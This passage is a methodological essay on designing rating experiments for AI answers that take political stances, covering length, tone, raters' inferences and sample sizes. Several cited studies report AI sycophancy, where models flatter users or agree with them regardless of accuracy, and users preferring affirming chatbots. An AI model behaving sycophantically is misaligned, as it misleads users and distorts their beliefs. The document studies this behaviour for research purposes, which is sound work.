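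Correcting one difference between answers can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising length when training a small language model shortened its answers but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Similarly, an editor who cuts a neutral answer from 220 words to 160 may make it sound more certain, because caveats are the easiest words to drop. The researcher has to check the answer's certainty and position again after the cuts.

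A researcher who crosses length with stance doesn't have to choose one length. She writes a short and a long version of each text, so she can see whether ratings peak at both lengths and estimate how much each extra word changes the rating. If she also crosses elaboration, she can separate the effect of padding from that of content. But crossing multiplies the number of texts. A ladder with seven rungs and three texts per rung has 21 texts. Two lengths make that 42, and two levels of elaboration make it 84, all of which need judges. Some will also read oddly, since a short text with many reasons is a list and a long text with few is padded. She can save work by crossing only the rungs that her critical comparisons use. If those are 0, +1 and +3, the full crossing takes 36 texts.

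The cheapest remedy is to let lengths vary, count the words, and adjust for them in the analysis:

rating = f(c) + d × words

Here f(c) is the rating curve at a constant length and *d* is the effect of each added word on the rating. This method keeps the texts natural, but it works only if length varies among texts on the same rung. With the four texts in the table, the fall in ratings from +2 to +3 could come from the policy or from the missing 70 words, and adding more raters would not show which.

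Even with several texts per rung, a close link between length and position makes the estimates imprecise. In a simple regression with a straight line for position, a correlation of *r* between position and length multiplies the variance of the position estimate by

1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.5 the factor is 1.3, and at r = 0.9 it is 5.3. The researcher can lower *r* before she collects any ratings by making some neutral answers short and some strong ones long. She also has to assume that an extra word affects the rating equally at every level of strength. Crossing length with strength would let her test this assumption.

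### Texts as treatments

Political scientists have studied the general problem as "texts as treatments". Egami, Fong and colleagues argued in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) that nearly all causal claims about texts depend on a simplified representation of them, such as "in favour" or "long". Fong and Grimmer call such a feature a *latent treatment* in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), because a researcher can change it only by changing the words, which may also change other features. If another feature changes with it and affects the outcome, the two effects are *aliased* and random assignment can't separate them, as with the surnames and occupations in the vignettes on fair pay.

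Fong and Grimmer give an invented example in which negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. An advertisement's focus on policy also affects turnout, and negative advertisements differ from others in how often they focus on policy. As a result, comparing people who saw negative advertisements with people who saw others gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though the advertisements were assigned at random.

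The problem is common in published research. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% were vulnerable to aliasing and 97% had only one text per condition.

Their own experiment used many texts to test whether telling Americans about past US commitments to Hong Kong would raise support for the protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and combined them with passages on other themes, such as the protesters' bravery, which made 555,660 possible texts. On a scale from 0 to 100, mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points in December 2019 and by 2.7 points in a replication in October 2020.

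A critic could object that many of the texts mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s, which might make the commitment seem more serious. Because only some versions had dates, Fong and Grimmer could control for them afterwards in the regression. The estimates barely changed, to 4.7 and 2.5. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment to answer the critic.

Using several texts per rung gives a study of AI answers the same protection, on a smaller scale. But a researcher who searches the texts for features that might explain the ratings will find some that match only by chance. She should look for features in one part of the data and estimate their effects in another, as Fong and Grimmer did in a separate analysis of Donald Trump's tweets.

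Later methods use language models to adjust for an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents a text, instead of counts of words and reasons. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, explain that a detailed embedding also reveals the treatment, so the analyst can't find treated and untreated texts with similar embeddings to compare, while a less detailed one misses some of the features that need adjusting for. They remove the information about the treatment from the embedding and adjust for what is left, which gave more accurate estimates in simulations based on real texts. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also use generative models to improve causal inference from texts. These methods suit large collections of texts, so for a ladder of 21 it makes more sense to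 count the words and reasons.

### When adjustment removes part of the effect

Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for the consequences of a treatment. For example, a negative advertisement usually has a negative tone, which they regard as part of what makes it negative. Similarly, the second set of reasons is part of what makes an answer neutral, and it makes the answer longer.

Suppose a 220-word neutral answer scores 5.0 and a 140-word answer recommending the weekend closure scores 4.7. At 0.5 points per 100 words, the neutral answer's extra 80 words account for 0.4 points, so adjusting for length turns its lead of 0.3 into a deficit of 0.1. A study can report both differences. A developer needs the unadjusted one, because a real system's neutral answers will be longer. The adjusted one is more useful for finding out whether people value neutrality in itself, but it describes a 140-word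 neutral answer, which might have to leave out part of the case for each side.

The distinction between a consequence and a confounder is hard to apply, even for Fong and Grimmer, who drew it. In their analysis of Trump's tweets, those attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored 45 points lower among Democrats than other tweets did, on a scale from −200 to +200. The difference fell to 34 points after they adjusted for whether a tweet expressed positive sentiment, which they treated as a possible confounder. But attacks are seldom positive, so by their own reasoning about negative advertisements, the 11 points removed by the adjustment may be part of the attacks' effect.

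Before adjusting for a feature, it helps to ask whether a competent writer could take the same position without it. An answer can support a permanent ban without an extra statistic, so adjusting for the statistic is safe. A neutral answer that gives reasons for only one side would be hard to write, so this test doesn't support adjusting for whether an answer gives reasons for both sides.

### An experiment on detail and confidence

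*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) crossed elaboration with certainty in AI answers and measured how far the answers changed people's beliefs, not how people rated them. The 304 participants, all in the United States, each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from Reddit. For each one, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely the claim was to be true or how far they agreed with the opinion. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side. They then read an AI response, said which side it took, and moved the slider again.

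Wu and colleagues gave the responses two levels of detail and three of confidence. Low-detail responses gave one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses gave at least two of each. Low-confidence responses used hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence responses used words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses used neither. Every participant saw all six combinations twice in each task. Half of the responses to opinions supported the participant's initial view and half opposed it. The responses to factual claims were always correct.

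The main outcome was *belief shift*, the distance a person moved toward the AI's side:

shift = a × (later belief − earlier belief)

where *a* is +1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who goes from 70 to 60 after reading an opposing comment has a shift of +10.

The average shift was 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium and 13.2 after high. In the regression, more detail added 3.7 points (standard error 1.2). Wu and colleagues coded the regression so that this figure compares detailed and sparse responses when both are hedged, though they found no clear sign that the effect of detail depended on confidence. They report the same average shift, 11.6, for detailed and sparse responses, which must be a mistake because the overall average is about 13.1. If 11.6 is right for sparse responses, the figure for detailed ones should be about 14.7.

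Wu and colleagues don't report controlling the word count, and responses with more sources, facts and statistics are almost certainly longer. The effect of detail could therefore come from the length, the evidence or the look of the citations. A larger shift also doesn't imply a higher rating.

Their most useful result for a rating study may be that participants misidentified the AI's side in 9.8% of trials. With only two options, some of the right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't tell was guessing, readers didn't know the AI's side in nearly 20% of trials. Misreading was about as common with detailed responses (362 cases) as with sparse ones (350), so extra evidence didn't make the side clearer.

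Misreading which side the AI had taken distorted the results. In 19.3% of trials people seemed to move away from the AI's view, but the figure fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues measured movement relative to the side participants thought the AI had taken. Such moves were most common after hedged responses, at 22.7%. The paper's regression on this point has the opposite sign, so it is safer to rely on the percentages.

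Misreading would also distort ratings in this way. Suppose a resident would give 5 points to an answer at +1 and 3 to one at −1, but mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. Her average ratings become 4.8 and 3.2, so the gap shrinks by a fifth.

Wu and colleagues also adjusted for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them. Participants reported this after reading the response, so the detail or confidence of the text could have influenced their answers. Actual agreement would have been a better control, especially for opinions, where the researchers had balanced it themselves. The resulting bias is probably small, because detail hardly affected how often participants misjudged whether the AI agreed.

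More information doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. An instruction to persuade with information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but made GPT models much less persuasive. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 12.7 when told to use information. The same instruction can evidently produce different texts from different models, so a researcher who wants to control elaboration should count the reasons and sources in each answer.

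### Who should judge the arguments

Counting doesn't measure quality, and adjusting for the raters' own judgments of quality fails because people rate arguments for their own side as stronger, a tendency known as the *prior attitude effect*. In one experiment, political scientists asked participants for their position on an issue they cared about deeply and on one that mattered less to them. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then wrote four arguments for and four against each position. On a seven-point scale of argument strength, participants rated the arguments for their position 2.69 points higher than those against it on the issue they cared about deeply, and 0.46 points higher on the other issue.

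Better writing probably doesn't explain the larger gap. When 200 other people compared GPT-3's arguments with human ones from the debate website Kialo, they judged GPT-3's stronger in 40% of comparisons between supporting arguments and 50% of those between opposing arguments.

An answer's stance therefore partly determines the quality score a rater gives it. Suppose each point of perceived quality adds 0.5 points to her rating of an answer. On an issue she cares about, an answer on her own side then gains 0.5 × 2.69 ≈ 1.3 points through perceived quality alone. A researcher who adjusts for the quality score removes those 1.3 points and so underestimates how much the rater cares about sides.

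It is better to have a separate panel judge argument quality, with equal numbers from each side, as when placing the texts on the ladder. If the arguments for and against restricting cars are equally good and every judge favours her own side by 2.69 points, a balanced panel gives both sets the same average. If 70% of the panel want fewer cars, the arguments for restricting them score higher by (0.7 − 0.3) × 2.69, or 1.1 points. A researcher who can't recruit equal numbers can average each side's scores separately and give the two averages equal weight.

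A balanced panel still gives skewed ratings if one side is more partisan than the other. If supporters favour their own arguments by 3 points and opponents favour theirs by 2, the supporting arguments average half a point higher even if they are no better. Comparing texts that recommend the same policy largely avoids this, because a judge's bias should affect them about equally. The panel can therefore identify the weakest of three texts supporting a permanent ban more reliably than it can judge whether those texts are better argued than the ones opposing it. Judges who care little about cars may be a better choice for that second comparison, because the gap was much smaller on less important issues.

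The researcher has to check the facts against their sources rather than leave factual accuracy to either group. The participants who read GPT-3's arguments also rated their accuracy on a four-point scale, and on issues they cared about, they rated arguments for their own side 1.22 points higher.

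## Controlling tone and what raters infer about the AI

Answers of equal length and quality can still differ in *tone*, the attitude an answer shows to its reader or to people on the other side. Tone can change along with stance. An answer that agrees with a resident about cars may open with "You're right to worry about the traffic", while one that disagrees may open by correcting her. A writer can cut the praise and the correction, but the resident may still draw conclusions about the AI from the recommendation itself. If the answer recommends a permanent ban, she may decide that campaigners built the AI and rate the answer lower for that reason.

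### Praise that comes with agreement

A resident at +1 who prefers answers that take no side might give the neutral answer 5 points and a mild answer on either side 4. If the mild answer on her side also praises her, and praise adds 1.5 points, she would rate it 5.5, above the neutral answer, and would seem to prefer answers that agree with her.

In answers from existing systems, tone and agreement will often change together, because training a model to sound warm can also make it agree more, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with an "objective" AI than with the baseline version (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and also found it less respectful. They may have been less satisfied because it agreed less or because it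 was less courteous, or they may have felt that disagreement was itself disrespectful.

On a stance ladder, every rater at a given rung reads the same text, so "You're right" flatters only the raters who agree with the answer. Answers are safer if they don't mention the reader, or if they welcome the reader's question rather than their opinion. The writer should also check how each answer treats opponents, since one that calls for a ban can easily end up calling drivers selfish.

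Courtesy can make disagreement harder to notice. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people recognised a chatbot's disagreement less reliably than its agreement, especially when the chatbot shared their party. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone softened the disagreement. The party label may matter more, because politeness alone should make disagreement harder to notice whichever party the chatbot belongs to. The study's results held among people who clearly recognised the chatbot's stance, but this is limited reassurance because people who notice disagreement may differ from those who miss it.

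### Crossing tone with agreement

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied tone and stance separately. Its 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adapted to their opinion or kept giving both sides, in a complimentary or neutral tone. The table shows how authentic they found the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Gives both sides | Adapts to the user |
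|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting lowered authenticity scores when it came with compliments and raised them when it didn't. These effects nearly cancel out when the scores are averaged over the two tones, giving 3.87 and 3.82.

The manipulation did not isolate praise. The complimentary AI's instructions suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement as well as praise, even when the AI was supposed to stay balanced. The neutral AI's instructions asked for concise, structured language, so the two AIs' answers probably also differed in length and formality. Participants rated the complimentary AI only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one, compared with 0.70 in a pretest. Sun and Wang report the smaller gap as statistically significant, but with standard errors of 0.11 for each score, it could easily be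 due to chance.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took four personal conflicts from Reddit in which other users had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o then rewrote each of its replies to reach the opposite verdict, using the arguments from the human reply but keeping its own style. It also rewrote all eight replies in the tone of a close friend, which made 16 texts in total. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the person in one conflict and read one reply.

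Agreement raised *moral trust*, the belief that the AI is honest and means well, by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The interaction between agreement and warmth was −0.63. If the 0.61 applies to the plain style, as the reported averages suggest, agreement made almost no difference to moral trust when the reply was warm. Its effect on willingness to use the AI again likewise fell from 0.83 points to 0.26, though that interaction was only just significant. An effect of agreement measured in a single tone may therefore not hold for a friendlier or colder system.

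### Identical instructions for three AIs

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to hold tone constant in live conversations about personal problems. They built three AIs from one version of GPT-4o. One affirmed what people said, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

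Because language models tend to affirm their users, the neutral AI's model wrote a reply with no instruction about stance, and a second pass then removed any validating language. The challenging AI had the same system prompt as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. The researchers checked whether the AIs behaved as intended by running benchmark tests before the studies, having a language model evaluate a sample of the conversations, and asking participants how much their AI had validated or challenged them.

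In one study, 391 people talked to either the affirming or the neutral AI. The affirming AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising people's strengths, with no clear difference in practical advice and new perspectives (0.07). In another study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabelled and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a study of 1,364 people that included a group with no AI, the affirming AI also kept its advantage over three weeks in helpfulness and in making people feel understood.

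Identical instructions do not guarantee an identical tone. The checks were meant to confirm that the AIs differed in how much they affirmed people, but equal tone needs its own check, such as whether people found all three equally polite. The second pass may have removed sympathy, such as "that sounds hard", along with agreement, so either could explain the higher score for emotional support. Sympathy and agreement may be impossible to separate in personal advice, and perceived warmth also changed with the level of validation in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026). Separating them is easier on public policy, because an answer can recommend closing streets at weekends without mentioning the reader.

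### What a strong answer suggests about the AI

When a survey describes an imaginary country as a democracy, readers also form beliefs about where it is and how rich it is. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain why this is a problem for experiments. Two versions of a text are *information equivalent* if readers of both have the same beliefs about the background, meaning everything relevant that the factor under study doesn't itself affect:

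B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Even when people are randomly assigned a version to read (*Z*), the two versions can lead them to believe different things about the background (*B*).

In a rating experiment, *Z* might be the answer at +1 or +3. The factor under study is the recommended policy, and the background includes who built the AI and what its developers think about cars. Dafoe and colleagues expect readers to update their beliefs about this background roughly as probability theory requires, using what they know about the world.

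For example, a resident might believe that campaigners against cars built 20% of AI systems. She expects those systems to recommend a permanent ban 60% of the time, and other systems to do so 10% of the time. After reading an answer that recommends the ban, she should put the probability that campaigners built the AI at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If campaigners' systems recommend the weekend closure 20% of the time and other systems 30%, reading that recommendation lowers the rater's probability that it came from a campaigners' system to 14%. Suppose she likes strong policies on her own side and would give the closure 5 points and the ban 6, but subtracts 3 points times this probability for each answer. Her scores become 4.6 and 4.2, so her rating falls as the answer nears the end of the scale, although she prefers the stronger policy.

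### Placebo questions

Researchers can detect such inferences with *placebo questions*, which are about things that the treatment should not change. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly described the country as a democracy or a non-democracy. They also asked about ten background features, including the country's region, main religion and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that people would not treat the features as results of its present government. In the basic version of the survey, the two groups differed in their beliefs about all ten features.

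According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo question is about something that readers could plausibly infer from the text, that could affect the outcome, and that the factor under study does not actually cause. "Who do you think paid for this AI?" meets all three conditions, because the funding came before the answer. "How biased is this answer?" fails the third, because recommending a ban may actually make an answer more one-sided. That question is still worth asking, but a difference between the mild and strong answers would not indicate a flaw in the design.

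Questions about competence are also useful, because taking a side can make an AI seem better or worse informed. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people praised the reasoning of a chatbot that opposed them, but trusted it less than one that gave both sides (4.56 versus 5.49). A study could ask raters how well they think the AI would explain how a fridge works. If an answer that strongly takes a side about cars lowers that score, raters either think the AI is less capable or dislike the answer so much that they mark down everything about the AI.

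The researcher also has to compare replies from people on different sides. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. As with the ratings, averaging over both sides could hide this difference.

Cheng and colleagues found no such difference when they counted how often participants described an AI as objective or fair. One reason may be that the agreeing AIs rarely told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language, as Stanford University (2026) notes. But the count included only remarks that participants volunteered, and some who suspected bias may not have mentioned it. A direct question should be more sensitive. It is best to ask a separate group who read the same randomly assigned texts, because asking about funding before the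 rating could create the suspicion the question is meant to measure.

### Telling raters where the answers came from

Asking raters to judge only the text probably won't stop them from making inferences about the AI. Dafoe and colleagues told some participants to think of the country in general terms, but those participants drew much the same inferences as everyone else. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about region or religion. The best remedy was a story in which chance determined the type of government. In the story, an officer shot at an elected president, who either survived, so that democracy continued, or died, after which the army took over.

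An experiment on AI answers can use the same remedy without inventing a story, because chance does decide which answer a rater sees. The researcher can say, "One AI wrote an answer for each of seven policies. A computer will pick one at random for you, and each is equally likely." Stating the odds matters, because when Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery for childcare places in another experiment, winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the employer. The text had not said how likely people were to win, so the winners may have assumed there were more places.

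Telling raters only the source of an answer gives them less information from which to draw inferences. For the version of their study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read AI-written replies and were told, at random, that a person or an AI had written them. The label didn't measurably change how much the replies affected people's belief that they were in the right. It was also false for those told that a person had written the reply. Researchers can truthfully tell raters which company's model wrote the answers, but raters may still wonder what the model was asked to write.

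The researcher can also give every rater the same facts about traffic and trade in the city centre, so that a call for a ban doesn't seem to rest on evidence that milder answers lack. But Dafoe and colleagues warn that holding one belief constant can strengthen another inference. A rater who would otherwise have thought that the AI had special knowledge may instead decide that it is biased.

### When the inference is part of the effect

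Removing an inference that raters make about the AI isn't always right, because perceived bias may be why ratings drop at the ends of the scale. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes testing such explanations by giving people information about the possible cause or withholding it. Researchers studying AI answers could tell a random half of raters that a computer chose the position, and tell the other half nothing about how it was chosen.

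| Note to raters | +1 | +3 | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| A computer chose the position | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

With these invented ratings, 0.8 of the one-point fall depends on what raters infer when they don't know how the position was chosen. That inference is a confound for someone who wants to know whether people object to the ban itself, so she should use the fall of 0.2. A developer who wants to know how people will rate a system that recommends bans needs the full one-point fall, because real users won't see the note.

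The comparison is imperfect because the note may do more than remove suspicion. Raters who know that the AI was told what to write may judge its writing skill instead of its advice, and so care less about the policy. Adding a placebo question about funding to both halves would show whether the note at least removed suspicion. Adjusting for raters' reports of the AI's bias would be worse, because those reports, like their judgments of argument quality, depend partly on whether they agree with the answer.

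### Checks before the main study

The researcher can have a separate group of readers rate randomly assigned texts from 1 to 7 for friendliness, respect and skill. The limits are examples, and she should set her own before she sees their ratings.

| Question | Result that makes the study unsafe to interpret |
|---|---|
| How friendly is the answer to the person asking? | Two rungs could differ by more than 0.3 points |
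| How respectful is it towards people who disagree? | Two rungs could differ by more than 0.3 points |
| Which side does it take, if any? | Errors could be over 5 percentage points more common on one rung than another |
| Who do you think paid for this AI? | The share naming a campaign group could differ by over 5 percentage points between +1 and +3 |
| How well would this AI explain how a fridge works? | Two rungs could differ by more than 0.3 points |

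The word "could" matters because a small pilot may fail to detect a difference. Suppose the strong answer seems 0.1 points friendlier than the mild one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the check still fails because the true gap could be 0.6, twice the limit. The limit should be stricter when the study is looking for a smaller effect. If each point of friendliness adds 0.6 points to a rating, a gap of 0.3 adds 0.18, which is small compared with a one-point fall in ratings but nearly as large as a fall of 0.2.

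Experiments need to ask raters about friendliness and flattery separately. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides chatbot flattery into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Trust was lower when people found a chatbot more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) but higher when they found it more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Two answers with the same overall score could get different ratings because one is obsequious and the other is excited.

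If the texts fail on friendliness or respect, the researcher can rewrite them and test them again. If they fail only on funding, rewriting is unlikely to help, because raters infer the funding from the recommendation itself. She can then add the note about random choice, or leave it out and report only how people rate strong answers, without claiming that people object to the policy.

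## Assigning answers to raters and setting the sample size

Once the texts have passed their checks, the researcher decides who reads which ones, in what order, and how many people and texts she needs. Mistakes here can spoil the experiment even if the ladder of answers is well built. If every resident reads all seven answers about cars, each rating depends partly on the other answers that resident has read. If 5,000 people rate a single text per rung, the study measures those seven texts very precisely, but the results may not hold for other texts on the same rungs.

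### Asking for the rater's position

The researcher needs to know a rater's own position before choosing which answers to show, because that position determines which comparisons can distinguish the rating rules. But asking about it may affect the ratings, since a resident who has just picked a policy from a list may start to judge answers by how far they are from that policy.

Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, tested whether asking about a related attitude first changes an experiment's result. They asked 1,590 people recruited online whether the government spends too much on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and randomly put four questions about racial resentment before or after this one. The word "welfare" moved replies by 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect was about 15% smaller among people who got the racial questions second.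 That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), but the study was too small to rule out a real one of that size. The result is also only partly reassuring for rating studies, because a question about car policy is much closer to a rating of an answer about cars than a question about racial resentment is to one about welfare spending.

A safer plan is to ask raters for their positions in a separate session a few days earlier, among similar questions on other topics, but some people won't come back. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gains from more precise designs depend on the sample staying the same size. If a quarter of people drop out, the researcher has to start with 400 to finish with 300.

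In the second session, she can repeat the position question just before a random half of the answers. If raters mark distant answers down more right after the question, the question is affecting their ratings. Asking twice also shows how reliable the recorded positions are. Suppose a fifth of the people recorded at +1 are actually at +2. Under the proximity rule, −(v − c)², people at +1 score the full ban 4 points below the weekend closure, while people at +2 score the two equally, so the average fall shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

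### One answer per question or several

In a *between-rater* design, each person rates one rung per question, and the researcher compares ratings from different people. In a *within-rater* design, each person rates several rungs, so the comparison isn't affected by some people scoring everything generously. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies in which measuring people repeatedly gave the same results as measuring them once, with more precision.

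Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 US adults. Everyone took part in six political experiments, with two randomly chosen to measure the outcome once and the other four to measure it twice. Measuring twice cut the standard error by a median of 49% but shrank the effects by 20% on average.

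The better design depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true difference between two rungs is 0.3 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 392 raters per rung, the between-rater design has a standard error of 0.107. The within-rater design would have about half that, 0.054, plus a bias of 0.06 (20% of 0.3). Its typical error combines the two, √(0.054² + 0.06²) = 0.081, so it does better than the between-rater design. But the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so beyond about 940 raters per rung the between-rater design has the smaller error.

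Precision isn't the only reason to show people several rungs. A between-rater design yields only the average curve of a group, which may not resemble anybody's. Suppose that half of the residents at +1 reward closeness and half reward strength:

| Raters at +1 | c = 0 | c = +1 | c = +2 | c = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward closeness | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward strength | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Average | 4 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 4.75 |

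The average curve peaks at +2, although no individual rater's curve peaks there. The researcher can notice this only if at least some raters score every answer in a ladder.

### When one answer changes the rating of the next

A resident who reads the permanent ban first may find the weekend closure pleasantly moderate. If she reads the closure first, the ban may seem more extreme than it would alone. These *contrast effects* can make a difference between rungs look larger, whereas repeated measurement usually makes differences look smaller.

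One experiment by Jordan and colleagues resembles a ladder because it varied a quantity, the distance between a respondent's home and a proposed clinic for opioid addiction. People said whether they would support the clinic if it were a quarter of a mile away or two miles away. Among respondents recruited through Prolific, the effect of distance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.071 when people rated one version and 0.126 when they rated both. Seeing both distances may have made people contrast them, but the effect barely changed in the other two samples, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

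Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out when such influences distort the result. Take two groups, one that rates the closure and then the ban, and one that rates them in the opposite order. The *carryover* is how much the first answer changes the rating of the second. If τ is the true difference between ban and closure, averaging both rounds gives

τ + δ/2

where δ is the average carryover onto the ban minus the average carryover onto the closure. If raters get tired and take 0.4 points off whatever comes second, δ is zero and the average is correct. Contrast is more harmful because it pushes the two ratings in opposite directions. Suppose that the ban truly scores 0.3 points lower, and that contrast takes 0.4 points off the ban when it comes second and adds 0.4 to the closure when it does. Then δ = −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8, and the averaged difference is −0.7,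 more than twice the true one.

Many researchers test whether the carryover gap δ is zero and average the two rounds if the result is not significant. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test is weak. In one of the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, with 453 people, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.34 points or more on a three-point scale, although the same sample could detect a treatment effect of 0.20 from the first round alone. If the true gap were 0.19, the 95% confidence intervals from this test-then-average procedure would contain the true effect only 43% of the time.

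They recommend reporting how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In eight papers they reanalysed, the estimated gap averaged about a third of the treatment effect, usually too small to overturn the conclusion. But most of those experiments didn't ask people to score neighbouring steps of one scale, where contrast should be strongest. The first rating each person gives is free of carryover, so a cautious researcher makes the study large enough to draw a conclusion from the first ratings alone.

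Varying the order of the answers helps only if it varies which answers follow which. The textbook chapter *Repeated Measures Design* describes the *Latin square*, which for three conditions uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each condition comes first, second and third once. But if A, B and C are the answers at 0, +1 and +3, two of the three groups read +3 immediately after +1, and no group reads +1 immediately after +3. With three answers, a study can easily use all six orders. With seven, the computer can draw a new random order for each person.

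The best way to avoid contrast effects is to give each rater one answer on each of several topics, so that she contributes several ratings without comparing two answers to the same question. She can rate a whole ladder of answers on one further topic at the end, when it can no longer affect her other ratings.

### Choosing rungs for each rater

Tomz and Van Houweling tailored their candidates to each voter. The researcher should likewise give each rater the answers for which the rules predict different ratings. Ratings from people at 0 or ±3 can't distinguish all the rules, so the most informative raters are one or two steps from the centre.

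For a rater at +1, the answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 cover all the useful pairs. A rater at +2 needs the answers at +1, +2 and +3, which also keeps the neutral answer out of the test for a peak. Raters at −1 get the answers at 0, −1, −2 and −3, and raters at −2 get those at −1, −2 and −3. Without these raters, the researcher couldn't tell whether people prefer strong answers or answers that favor restrictions on cars.

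When raters are given answers chosen to suit their own positions, only some average scores can be compared. If only supporters of restrictions rate the answer backing a full ban, and only opponents rate the one backing an end to all limits, the two averages can't be compared. The researcher has to compare answers among raters who share a position, because within that group the answers were assigned at random.

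Tailoring also affects what raters may conclude about the AI. Raters who read one agreeable answer after another may decide that the system flatters them, so they should also read a few answers from the other side. The researcher can no longer tell raters that all seven answers were equally likely, as in an untailored study, but can truthfully say that a computer chose the answer from several.

### How many raters

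For two rungs rated by separate groups, the number of raters each rung needs is

n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 1.5 and d = 0.3, each rung needs about 392 raters. Halving *d* to 0.15 would quadruple that.

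Showing that ratings peak takes a larger sample because it requires two tests, one for the rise and one for the fall. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both succeed only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. For both to succeed 80% of the time, each must have a power of √0.8, or about 89%. This changes the power term in the sample-size formula from 0.84 to 1.25 and raises the required sample to about 515 per rung.

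This is slightly cautious for three rungs because both tests use the middle rung's ratings. If the middle rung happens to score high, the rise and the fall both look larger. With 392 raters per rung, the chance of finding both is about 69%, and raising it to 80% takes about 490 per rung.

These numbers are for raters who share a position. If 15% of people are at +1 on cars, finding 515 of them for each of four rungs, or 2,060 in total, means screening about 13,700 people (2,060 / 0.15). Using several topics avoids much of this screening, since someone at +3 on cars may well be at +1 on the four-day week.

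### How many texts

Two texts that recommend the same weekend closure will still differ in how much people like them, however carefully the writer matched their length and tone. The formula for the number of raters doesn't account for this variation, because it treats the chosen texts as the only possible ones.

Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), describe this problem in research on child witnesses. Several studies had filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony and asked people how credible each was. Some found children less credible, some found them more so, and some found no difference. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 42 witnesses, 14 each aged 8, 12 and adult, and had seven people judge each one. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, so the earlier studies had mostly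 compared one particular child with one particular adult. Wells and Windschitl argue that the effective sample size of such a study is one, however many people take part.

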